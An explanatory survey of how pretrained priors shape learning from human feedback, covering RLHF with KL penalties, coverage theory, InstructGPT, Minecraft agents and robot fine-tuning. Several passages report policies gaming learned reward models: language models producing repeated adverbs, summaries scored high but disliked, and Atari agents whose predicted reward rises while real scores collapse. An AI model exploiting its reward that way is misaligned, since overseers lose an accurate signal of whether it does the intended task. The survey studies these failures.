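A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information, however well the question is chosen. If each answer to a random question already gives half a bit about the goal, choosing better questions can at most halve the work. Cutting the 2,500 hours for 10,000 situations to 25 hours would be a hundredfold reduction, and most of it would have to come from using feedback on one situation to determine what to do in dozens of others.

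## What a pretrained behavioural prior changes

The agents in the earlier experiments could start by acting at random because they soon did something worth praising, or at least preferring. That rarely happens with text. Suppose a trainer wants an untrained agent to write one particular sentence, and says "good" or "bad" after each attempt. The agent writes in *tokens*, the words and word fragments that language models use, and chooses each one from about 50,000. If the sentence is 20 tokens long, there are 50,000²⁰ possible strings, so a random attempt has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴ of being right, and the trainer would almost certainly give up before having a reason to say "good".

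An agent could identify one string out of 50,000²⁰ with about 312 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions, since the choice takes only about 312 bits. But the trainer will almost certainly judge a random string "bad", so that feedback gives the agent almost no information.

If a trainer judges each token as it appears, the number of judgements need not grow exponentially with the length of the sentence. An agent that never repeats a rejected token would need about 25,000 rejections to find each correct one, or 500,000 for the whole sentence. At the rate Deep TAMER's trainers gave feedback, that would take about 174 hours.

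*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a general version of this contrast. It considers a learner that starts by giving equal probability to every response of N tokens, with k choices for each token. In the worst case, the number of judgements the learner needs grows as k^N if it can get them only on whole responses, but as N × k if it can get them on each partial response. The proof assumes that every prompt has exactly one correct response, and that a linear function of known features separates each correct token from the alternatives.

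The example makes writing look harder than it is, because many different sentences would usually be acceptable. But even if 1,000 tokens were acceptable at every position, a random string would succeed only about once in 10³⁴ attempts. Learners also generalise, so a few hundred rejections might teach an agent to avoid every string that begins with a comma. And a person comparing two bad strings can sometimes prefer one. An agent could in principle improve gradually from such comparisons, but small improvements are hard to see in random text.

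A language model starts much closer to the goal. If it assigns each token of the sentence a probability of 80 per cent given the preceding ones, it writes the whole sentence in about 1.2 per cent of attempts.

### Raising the reward without leaving the prior

Developers want the second stage of training to raise the reward without destroying the behaviour they started with. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the prior:

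E[r(y)] − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here π₀ is the prior, π is the new policy, and r(y) is the reward for response y to a given prompt, usually predicted by a reward model. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and grows as π gives more probability to responses that π₀ rarely produces. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

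Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the form of the best policy:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the objective equals β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose the prior gives the response people want a probability of 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99. If that response has reward r and all others have reward 0, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight β multiplies its odds by e^(r/β). Raising its probability to 50 per cent takes a factor of 99, so r/β must be about 4.6. The new policy's KL divergence from the prior is then about 2.3 bits. The learner must also sample the response before reinforcing it, and at 1 per cent it needs 69 draws for an even chance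 of doing so.

With the same formula, an r/β of about 216 would raise the probability of the 20-token sentence from 10⁻⁹⁴ to 50 per cent. But the formula describes the best policy, not how to find it. In practice no learner would ever draw the sentence, so it could not learn that the sentence deserved a high reward. If the prior gives a response a probability of exactly 0, no reward can raise that probability.

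A pretrained language model contributes to this procedure in three distinct ways. It provides coverage, so that good responses appear among the samples. It provides a representation of text that the reward model can reuse, so the reward model doesn't have to learn one from people's judgements. It also serves as the reference point for the penalty, which keeps the output intelligible when the reward model is wrong. The first and third require a model that can generate text, but a pretrained encoder that can't might provide the representation equally well.

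### From cheerful sentences to instructions

Ziegler and colleagues applied the 2017 comparison method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million *parameters*, or adjustable weights. In two of their tasks, the model had to write the next 24 tokens of a book passage, cheerfully in one task and with vivid physical description in the other. People picked the best of four continuations. After the model was tuned on 5,000 choices, people preferred its continuations 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description when comparing them with the original model's. Collecting 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement.

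These amounts of feedback and practice are close to those used in learning from scratch. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game, although a choice among four options, as in Ziegler and colleagues' work, can carry twice as much information as a choice between two. Ziegler and colleagues' policy practised on 2 million continuations, or 48 million tokens, while each Atari agent took 50 million steps. The prior allowed a similar amount of feedback and practice to produce readable English, where an untrained agent would still have been emitting random tokens. It did not obviously reduce the amount needed in the second stage.

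The reward model began as a copy of the language model with a new final layer, because scoring text required understanding it. People judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty, which held the policy close to the original language model, to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, the policy produced strings of repeated adverbs that the reward model scored highly but no reader would accept.

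A penalty for moving away from the pretrained model can keep a policy's text readable, but it doesn't ensure that the content is what people want. In one case, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward but also changed the penalty in a way that kept the policy close to natural language. The instructions told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model, now rewarded for low ratings, soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt.

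Summarising news articles and Reddit posts was harder, even with 60,000 labels. The tuned models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. People preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of the Reddit posts and 84 per cent of the news articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the original model sometimes copied, that its copied summaries were accurate, and that feedback reinforced the copying. They also suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. If so, labellers rewarded an easy solution that was available because the original model already produced it.

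Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit posts with larger models and supervised the labellers more closely. They first trained the models to imitate human summaries, then trained them further using 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model about ten times larger that was trained only to imitate summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback did better than both, partly because its summaries were longer.

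Labelling the training set of summary comparisons took thousands of hours. Even 2,000 hours would come to nearly two minutes per comparison, at least 20 times as long as people needed to compare video clips. A pretrained prior does not reduce the time people need to read a text. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test whether spending the same effort on writing good summaries would have worked as well.

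They tested how much the penalty for moving away from the starting model mattered by training policies with it set at different strengths. As the policies moved further away, people at first liked their summaries more and then less. Eventually, the summaries that the reward model scored highest were ones that people tended to like least. The Pong agents in 2017 had exploited their reward model in much the same way. The penalty offers some protection between rounds of labelling but does not entirely replace new labels. In Ziegler and colleagues' Reddit task, people preferred the policy trained with continuing feedback to one trained only on labels of the original model's outputs, by 64 per cent to 36 in the table of results (the introduction gives 71 per cent).

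Stiennon and colleagues also found that doubling the number of human comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 per cent, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 per cent. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies much of what a reward model needs. But larger models' greater capacity could also explain the result, and the study included no reward model without pretraining.

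*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, moved from single tasks to whatever customers typed. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for some 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine model responses for each of 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then used a further 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, but pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

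| Project | Largest tuned model | Human feedback | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 774 million parameters | 5,000 choices among four for each style, 60,000 for each summary task | 2 million practice responses per policy |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 6.7 billion | 64,832 comparisons | About 320 GPU-days; thousands of hours of labelling |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 175 billion | Example answers to 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000 | 65 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 to pretrain the model |

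Tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to pretrain it. People preferred the output of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Most of the project's 33,000 ranked prompts also received only one ranking, from one person. The tuned model still did well on prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. It could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although more than 96 per cent of the training data was in English and little of it concerned code.

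GPT-3 already had some of this ability and could handle such tasks with more careful prompting. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85 per cent of the time over plain GPT-3, but only 71 per cent of the time over GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt. The feedback worked partly by making existing behaviour the default.

### Human preferences in current training

In 2025 and 2026, developers still pretrained models before applying feedback, but the feedback often came from a program. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu note that reinforcement learning has been particularly successful in mathematics and coding, where software can check an answer. Human preferences are most useful where no such check exists, such as judging whether a summary is helpful or an answer has the right tone. Both kinds of feedback enter the objective as the reward r(y).

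*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds little agreement among the training recipes for leading open models, even about which objective to optimise. Some recipes periodically replace π₀ with the latest version of the policy, so the penalty discourages sudden change without permanently tying the model to its original behaviour.

### What coverage costs, and who pays

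The simplest way to use a prior is *best-of-N* sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) work out what this requires of the pretrained model. They consider the probability that a response drawn from a target policy, such as one that answers correctly, is at least N times as likely under the target as under the model. If this probability is 5 per cent for N = 100, then 5 per cent of the target's responses are ones the model produces at most a hundredth as often as the target does. They prove that best-of-N's reward falls short of the target's by this probability, up to constant factors. Good coverage, meaning a low value of this probability, is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

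Chen and colleagues show that learning to predict the next token can improve coverage of whole responses faster than it reduces the KL divergence between the data and the model. Small errors at each token add up, so the divergence can grow in proportion to the length of the text. A simple bound based on it would then require exponentially many samples for long responses, but coverage can avoid this dependence on length. In a small graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse while the divergence kept improving, so a better predictor is not always a better starting point. The analysis assumes that some model in the class can match the data exactly and that the data already contain good responses at a reasonable rate, so it gives no guarantee for a prior fitted to text without the wanted behaviour.

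Human feedback adds a second cost, because people are slower than computers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count two things separately: how many responses the learner draws from the model, and how many of them it asks someone to judge. They measure coverage by the largest ratio between the best policy's probability for a response and the prior's,

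C = max π*(y) / π₀(y).

In the example where a response rises from 1 to 50 per cent, C is 50. If rewards lie between 0 and R, C cannot exceed e^(R/β), so a stronger tether (a larger β) also limits how rare the wanted behaviour can be before training if it is to become common afterwards.

Foster and colleagues study policies of the form π₀(y) e^(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β), divided by a constant, where φ(y) is a list of d features of the response and θ holds the weights to learn. This resembles adjusting only the last layer of a network. They assume that some θ gives the best policy, which makes differences in reward linear in the features. With a maximum reward of 1, they prove that the number of draws must in the worst case be at least a constant times

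min(e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C).

The proof uses a case in which the prior rarely produces the one good response. A learner must either search the weights blindly or keep sampling from the prior until that response appears, unless it asks for judgements of at least an eighth of all possible responses.

The number of human judgements need not grow with C. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of responses but asks for a judgement only when a pair's features differ enough from those of pairs already judged. The number of judgements then depends on d, β and the required accuracy, while the number of draws grows with C. In this setting, poor coverage requires more computation but not necessarily more judgements. A learner that simply asks about whatever its current policy produces can also need more judgements as C grows.

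SpannerSampling evaluates responses in pairs, and Foster and colleagues say it extends readily to preferences. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) addresses preferences directly and proves that a learner can do well without special exploration, because the KL penalty keeps every candidate for the best policy within a bounded ratio of the prior. If a fixed dataset covers the best policy, the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), which also addresses preferences, assumes that the prior doesn't strongly favour responses that people clearly dislike. It recommends a weaker KL penalty when the prior departs far from people's preferences. A prior that produces fluent text can therefore be a handicap if it favours responses people dislike.

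Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu reach a more pessimistic result for feedback that marks whole answers right or wrong. If the prior gives the correct answer a probability α, the number of reward queries needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/α + 1/ε, which is manageable when α is 1 per cent. But on prompts where the prior does no better than random tokens, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. In their worst case, this kind of feedback can add little, because lowering the average error much below what pretraining achieved takes exponentially many queries.

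This does not contradict Foster and colleagues. In their setting, a learner can still infer something about the weights, and hence about better responses, from the rewards of poor responses, whereas it can infer almost nothing from being told only that a response is wrong. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also count queries to a learned reward model, which use computer time but no further human labour.

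Both papers avoid the exponential by working with smaller pieces. If the best policy makes each token at most twice as likely as the prior does, it can still make a 20-token response about a million times as likely. When the best policy can be written token by token in the same linear form, Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose computation depends on the per-token factor of two and grows only polynomially with length. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) proves a similar result for training that progresses from short problems to long ones. The model needs coverage only at the shorter length, and training extends that coverage to longer problems.

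### Losing coverage during training

Reinforcement learning can also waste a good prior. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the starting model needs at most six draws on average to produce the best response. Training then makes that response exponentially rare before its probability eventually recovers. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer watching the reward would see nothing wrong until progress stalled.

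A smaller example shows how this can begin. Suppose a policy produces the best answer, worth 1, 20 per cent of the time and a decent answer, worth 0.9, 60 per cent of the time. It spreads the remaining 20 per cent thinly over many worthless answers, so the average reward is 0.74. A policy-gradient step raises each answer's preference in proportion to its probability times its advantage over this average. That comes to 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 for the best answer and 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 for the decent one, which gains more because the policy already produces it more often. With a step size of 1, the average reward rises to about 0.75, but the probability of the best answer falls from 20 to 19.7 per cent.

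Penalising distance from a fixed prior π₀ does not prevent the collapse in Huang and colleagues' construction. If the penalty weight β is large, the policy can't move far enough from π₀ to become nearly optimal. If β is small enough to allow that, the penalty starts to counteract the collapse only after the best answer's probability has fallen almost to zero. The learner can avoid this by taking a short, heavily penalised step, adopting the result as the new π₀, and repeating. Huang and colleagues prove that several common algorithms reach a near-optimal policy this way, and that the resources required depend on the original model's coverage. Their guarantees cover policies that are linear in fixed, pretrained features.

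### Whether feedback can teach something new

If training only amplifies what a prior already produces, a model trained with feedback should solve few problems that the original could not solve given enough attempts. Recent tests of this idea use mathematics or search tasks whose scores don't depend on human preferences. They report *pass@k* (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) or a similar measure.

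*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all of them within 64 attempts, and its success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5 per cent. Training made the model reliable on problems it could previously solve only some of the time. The paper also finds that longer training can modestly improve reasoning, so it does not rule out new learning.

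*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate by 2.1 percentage points, but that the original model solved more distinct problems with 64 attempts. It concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens a model without expanding what it can do. The test had only 30 problems, so a single problem can account for a gap of a few points. Still, the direction of the result matches Huang and colleagues' warning that coverage can shrink as reward rises.

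*KARL* (2026) gives contrary evidence from a model trained to search for and combine information. After three rounds of training, the model's best result in two attempts was better than the original model's best in sixteen. The training set excluded problems that the original model never solved, yet the trained model solved some problems of that kind. The paper takes these results as proof that training expanded the model's abilities.

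Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that. A model that produces a correct answer 1 per cent of the time has about an 85 per cent chance of missing it in all sixteen attempts, and reinforcement over many problems could easily make such an answer common. A language model also gives almost every string some tiny probability, so whether a behaviour is "new" depends on how many attempts we count. A probability above zero isn't enough to say that a model can produce a behaviour, since even random typing has some chance of producing the 20-token sentence.

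Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on what the starting model can already do. If the model produces complete solutions within a feasible number of samples, feedback amplifies them. If it doesn't, but can perform each component skill separately, the difficulty is combining them. If the skills are missing, the model has to acquire them some other way. Qu tests this scheme on artificial tasks with three small language models. The scheme would explain why a search task with many separable steps might show more apparent novelty than a school mathematics problem.

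The need for a prior also depends on the kind of feedback. Christiano and colleagues' one-legged robot learned to do backflips, although its random starting policy almost certainly never performed one. People could prefer a clumsy hop to a fall, and later a half-turn to a hop, so each comparison guided the robot towards behaviour it had not yet shown. A check that marks only the final result right or wrong gives no credit for a half-turn, so the first success has to come from the prior.

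## Games and robots trained with and without a prior

Research on text rarely includes a baseline without pretraining, because people can't usefully compare two strings of random tokens. Games and robots allow a cleaner test. Even an untrained agent can do something in them, and researchers can change only the starting policy while keeping the task, feedback and learning algorithm the same. However, few experiments keep all three the same, and some of the most striking use a programmed reward instead of human feedback.

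### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games with the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues. Some agents started from an untrained policy, and others first learned to imitate an expert game tester, who had recorded between 12 and 84 minutes of play for each game. In this first stage, the imitating agents learned to give the expert's action a higher estimated value than any other action. This gave them a narrow behavioural prior, fitted to one person's play of one game. Every agent then played for 50 million steps, learning from a reward model fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons.

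The table gives the average scores of agents trained with 6,800 comparisons from a simulated trainer. The agents in the third column also learned from extra pairs of clips, which the program labelled automatically on the assumption that any clip of the expert was better than a clip of the agent's early play.

| Game | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons | The expert |
|---|---|---|---|
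| Montezuma's Revenge | No progress | 3,000 | 33,220 |
| Private Eye | No progress | 52,000 | 72,415 |
| Hero | No gain from extra comparisons | 35,000 | 71,023 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 14,000 | 89,210 |
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 4,100 | 16,204 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | −8 |
| Breakout | 100 | 85 | 38 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 500 | 74,374 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,200 | 641 |

Demonstrations helped greatly in the first four games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to cross a room full of hazards before scoring anything, and an untrained agent almost never does. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement, and half worked about as well as the full set. In most of the other games demonstrations made no significant difference. In Enduro they hurt performance, because the expert drove worse than the agents trained on comparisons alone, and the algorithm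 kept pulling the agent back towards the expert's play. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 survey mentions a similar result in the board game Go, where a program that learned from scratch outperformed an earlier one that had started by imitating human experts. The Go programs learned from wins and losses, not from human feedback.

About 1,000 comparisons were enough to improve on pure imitation in at least seven of the nine games. The exception was Private Eye, where comparisons seriously damaged what the agent had learned from the expert unless the program also added the automatic labels.

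Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Qbert, an agent trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outscored one trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Providing the feedback for the first agent would take a person about three hours, including 84 minutes of recorded play, compared with nine hours for the second.

The comparison between agents with and without demonstrations used only simulated answers, and people gave feedback only to agents that had demonstrations. The simulated answer was a tie when neither clip contained any points, but people can still prefer the clip that shows more progress, as they did in Enduro in 2017. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how badly an agent without a prior would do with human feedback. Among agents with demonstrations, however, human feedback worked clearly less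 well than simulated answers in Montezuma's Revenge, Breakout and Pong, and better only in BeamRider.

Demonstrations gave the agents a better starting point, and the program also kept the expert's play in memory and trained on it throughout the 50 million steps. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the pressure to imitate the expert, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those two games, the agents evidently needed the expert's example during training as well as before it.

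The choice of learning algorithm could matter as much as the demonstrations. In BeamRider, demonstrations and automatic labels raised the score from 3,000 to 4,100. The 2017 agents, which used a different reinforcement learner, had scored about 10,000 with 5,500 comparisons and no demonstrations. In Breakout, the newer learner did better, scoring 100 points to the 2017 learner's 20.

Pretraining the reward model's vision helped much less than demonstrations did. Ibarz and colleagues built the reward model on layers from a network trained to classify photographs, which slightly reduced the number of comparisons needed in a few games. This fits the idea that the agents in Montezuma's Revenge lacked useful behaviour to learn from, more than they lacked a way to interpret the screen.

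Demonstrations also did not remove the need for continuing feedback. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run on each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent found loopholes in the reward model, so the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. These are three of the four games in which demonstrations had helped most.

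### Minecraft with a programmed reward

A prior for an open-ended game needs far more data than the hour of play an expert can record for an Atari game. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, built one for Minecraft from about 70,000 hours of online video. The videos did not record which keys the players had pressed, so the researchers at OpenAI first paid contractors to play while a program logged their actions. A network trained on 1,962 hours of this play learned to infer each action from the frames before and after it, and then labelled the online videos. Inferring an action is easier when later frames are available, and the researchers found that 100 hours of contractor play, costing about $2,000, would have been nearly as good. A second network then learned to predict the players' next action from past frames alone, which made it a policy that could play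 the game.

This policy used a mouse and keyboard, as people do, and acted 20 times a second. With no further training, it chopped down trees, swam, hunted animals and occasionally built a crafting table, which players need to make most tools. It built 0.19 tables per hour, while the contractors built 5.44.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which usually takes proficient players more than 20. A programmed reward gave points for each item along the way, such as logs, a stone pickaxe and iron ore, so no person judged the agent's behaviour. Each agent played about 1.4 million ten-minute games, or nearly 27 years of continuous play.

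| Starting policy | Final reward | How far the agent got |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Almost none | Sometimes collected sticks |
| Pretrained on all videos | About 13 | Mined iron ore and made furnaces |
| Also trained on videos of the early game | About 25 | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of games |

The agent that started untrained failed at the first step, collecting a log, which requires holding down the attack button for 60 consecutive actions while facing a tree. An agent that presses the button at random half the time would hold it that long about once in 2⁶⁰ attempts, or once in a billion billion. Over all 16.8 billion frames of training, its chance of doing so even once would be less than one in 50 million.

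The agent in the second row of the table failed in a similar way, but much later in the game. It could make a furnace but never learned to smelt iron in it, probably because the pretrained policy almost never did so even when it had the materials. Training the pretrained policy further to imitate players in their first few minutes removed this obstacle. The resulting agent collected diamonds in almost 20 per cent of games, compared with 15 per cent for human players with the same goal and time limit. It made the pickaxe itself in 2.5 per cent of games, compared with 12 per cent for the human players.

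Starting from the prior was not enough, because training could destroy it. Without a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy, the agent in the third row learned to collect only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which it could already obtain before reinforcement learning. While it practised these, it apparently forgot skills it would have needed later. Baker and colleagues' penalty was a KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one usually used for language models. It averages over the pretrained policy's actions, so it becomes large when the new policy stops doing something the old one did often. This makes it well suited to preserving skills that have not yet earned any reward.

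This is the clearest test of a behavioural prior in a control task, since the game, reward and basic learning algorithm were the same in every row. The one unavoidable difference was that the untrained agent had no prior to stay close to, so the researchers rewarded it for varying its actions instead. But the experiment tests whether a prior helps an agent find rewards, not whether it helps people teach. A trainer watching the untrained agent could have praised it for turning towards a tree or holding the button a little longer, neither of which earned any programmed reward.

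### Minecraft with human judges

The MineRL BASALT competitions set Minecraft tasks with no programmed reward. Agents had to find a cave, build a waterfall and take a picture of it, pen up farm animals, and build a house in the style of a village. People watched videos of two agents at a time and chose the one that had done better. A rating system similar to chess ratings turned these choices into scores. The organisers supplied recordings of people doing each task and allowed each team up to ten hours of human feedback during training.

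*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of the leading teams used live human feedback. The winners combined hand-written rules with a navigation policy that imitated people, and the runners-up relied on imitation alone. The third-placed team tried the method of Ibarz and colleagues but ran out of time to collect human answers, so they used a program to label the clips. It preferred people to agents, agents to random play, and later clips to earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with more than 80 per cent accuracy, but training on it did not visibly improve the agents, and the team left it out of their entry. The model may have learned to tell people from agents without learning to judge how well a task was done.

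Simple imitation also had problems. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) describes an agent that learned to walk up to waterfalls but seldom made one. Pouring the water is a single action among thousands in each recording, so a policy that copies people's most common actions can miss it. To cover a task, a prior must give enough probability to every essential step, including the least likely one.

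In 2022 the organisers gave every team the VPT model as a starting point and focused the competition on improving it with human feedback. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report that all the agents could now navigate the game world and differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently.

| Entry | Main method | Average score |
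|---|---|---|
| Two human players | – | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | Scripts, image detectors and VPT | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | Copying actions from similar recorded situations | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | VPT and imitation | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | VPT, imitation and human comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | VPT, imitation and a reward model | −0.38 |
| Random agent | – | −1.35 |

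The two teams that built reward models from preferences did no better than the baseline, which had no such model. This suggests that a strong prior is not enough by itself to make preference learning work. But the teams had little computing time and human feedback for a hard problem. The organisers retrained each finalist's agents for all four tasks in at most four days on one graphics processor (GPU). The limits allowed an average of one GPU-day and two and a half hours of human feedback per task, enough feedback for perhaps 1,900 comparisons. Baker and colleagues had used 80 GPUs for about six days to teach a single task with a programmed reward. KABasalt's team had also spent much of its effort on getting the VPT model to work with standard reinforcement-learning software.

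The competition also cannot show how much VPT contributed, because nobody entered a preference-trained agent without it. Scores from 2021 and 2022 are not comparable either, because each score depends on the other entries that year.

### Reward models that have seen other tasks

A prior can also describe what people are likely to want, while the agent still learns its behaviour from scratch. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) pretrains a reward model on comparisons from a range of earlier tasks and then adapts it to a new one. Pretraining looks for weights that a few steps of learning can turn into a good reward model for any of the earlier tasks. On the new task, the program chooses questions by how much several reward models disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did. After each round of answers, it resets the model to its pretrained weights and refits it to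 all the answers so far, which stops early answers from pulling the model too far from what it learned in pretraining.

Suppose the earlier tasks all involved moving a robot's hand to one of 16 objects. An untrained reward model would have to learn from people's answers that distance matters, that closer is better, and which object they have in mind. A pretrained one could already represent the first two facts, so it would only have to learn which object. Four perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify it, because 2⁴ is 16.

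The approach needs fewer comparisons for each new task, but only after training on comparisons from earlier tasks. In the experiments, a program generated those earlier comparisons from known rewards, so they took no human time. If people had to supply them, the approach would save effort overall only when used on many new tasks. The new task must also resemble the old ones, because a model that has learned only to reward closeness would be a poor starting point for teaching a robot to keep its distance.

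Pretraining the reward in this way reduces what the trainer has to communicate, but unlike pretraining the policy, it doesn't make useful behaviour more common at the start of training. The untrained Minecraft agent had a detailed reward function but failed because it never collected the first log.

### Robots that start from a pretrained policy

Robots cannot practise for decades, so a good starting policy is especially useful in robotics. Since about 2023, several laboratories have trained *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They learn by imitating large collections of recorded robot behaviour, so they are behavioural priors. These models can often perform a task roughly but fail at the parts that need precision, such as lining up a plug with a socket.

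In this work, the person watching most often gives feedback by taking over the controls to correct the robot when it is about to fail, instead of just telling it which way to adjust an action.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) came close to testing the prior directly in *ConRFT*, which covered eight tasks with a real robot arm. Their policy started from Octo, a small pretrained model, and learned from 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task. It then practised for 15 to 90 minutes, while a person corrected it and a trained image classifier judged whether each attempt had succeeded. For comparison, they trained policies from scratch for the same number of practice episodes with HIL-SERL, an earlier method that also combines reinforcement learning with human corrections.

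| Task | Minutes of practice | From scratch | Pretrained, before practice | Pretrained, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 45 | 15% | 50% | 90% |
| Put down a spoon | 45 | 60% | 55% | 100% |
| Open a drawer | 15 | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| Pick up bread | 45 | 45% | 55% | 100% |
| Open a toaster | 30 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Put bread in a toaster | 60 | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| Insert a chair wheel | 60 | 5% | 35% | 80% |
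| Hang a decorative knot | 90 | 15% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 49 | 31.9% | 39.4% | 96.3% |

After practice, the policies trained from scratch still did worse on average than the pretrained policies had done before practice. They also needed more corrections and collided with things more often, especially early on. Chen and colleagues say that HIL-SERL can eventually learn these tasks well, but usually needs more than two hours for each. This suggests that the prior reduced training time and damage but wasn't necessary for learning the tasks.

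Not all of the 64-point gap is due to the prior, because the two methods also used different learning algorithms. When the researchers started from Octo in the same experiment and simply trained it to imitate the corrections, the average success rate was 65 per cent, about 31 points below their own method. This suggests how much the choice of algorithm can matter. A cleaner test would run the same algorithm with Octo's weights and again with random ones.

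A smaller comparison on three of the tasks used 150 human demonstrations of each and no feedback afterwards. Octo succeeded 58 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for an imitation learner without this pretraining. These two also differed in design, but the gap is much narrower, which suggests that a prior may matter less when people provide many complete examples.

### Corrections to a frozen model

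More recent work starts from larger models and often leaves them unchanged. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) further trained π0.5, a pretrained robot model, on demonstrations of each task and then froze it. The frozen model proposes a short sequence of movements, which a small new network adjusts. Only this network and its supporting components learn from practice and corrections.

People correct some aspects of a movement more consistently than others. A person guiding a plug may always fix its height in the same way but turn the wrist differently each time. BEE therefore trains a model to predict both the average correction for each joint and how much corrections vary. It then limits how far the policy may depart from the predicted correction, dividing each squared departure by the variance for that joint. This gives the robot more freedom to find out what works where people are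 inconsistent. If corrections to one joint vary by 1 degree and corrections to another by 3, a departure of 3 degrees counts as 9 for the first joint and 1 for the second. Zhao and colleagues measured about this threefold difference in variation between the most and least consistent joints of the arm.

BEE and a rival method, RLT, used the same 20 recorded episodes of corrections and the same number of practice episodes. RLT also keeps the pretrained model frozen, but it treats each correction as though the model had generated it. Success rates come from 60 trials per task.

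| Task | Before practice | RLT | BEE | Steps under human control with BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 100.0% | 12.2% |
| Hang up a snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 17.0% |
| Align a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 65.3% |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 27.4% |
| Average | 38.8% | 57.5% | 91.2% | 30.5% |

People contributed much more in some tasks than in others, which the average doesn't show. In the cloth task, they controlled the robot for almost two thirds of its training steps, so much of its experience was effectively demonstrations. With the phone charger, the model already succeeded nine times out of ten at the final insertion, the only part the researchers trained or tested. RLT lowered that success rate, and needed about three times as much practice to reach 96.7 per cent. A robot that starts with a good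 prior can therefore still get worse if its learning rule uses feedback badly.

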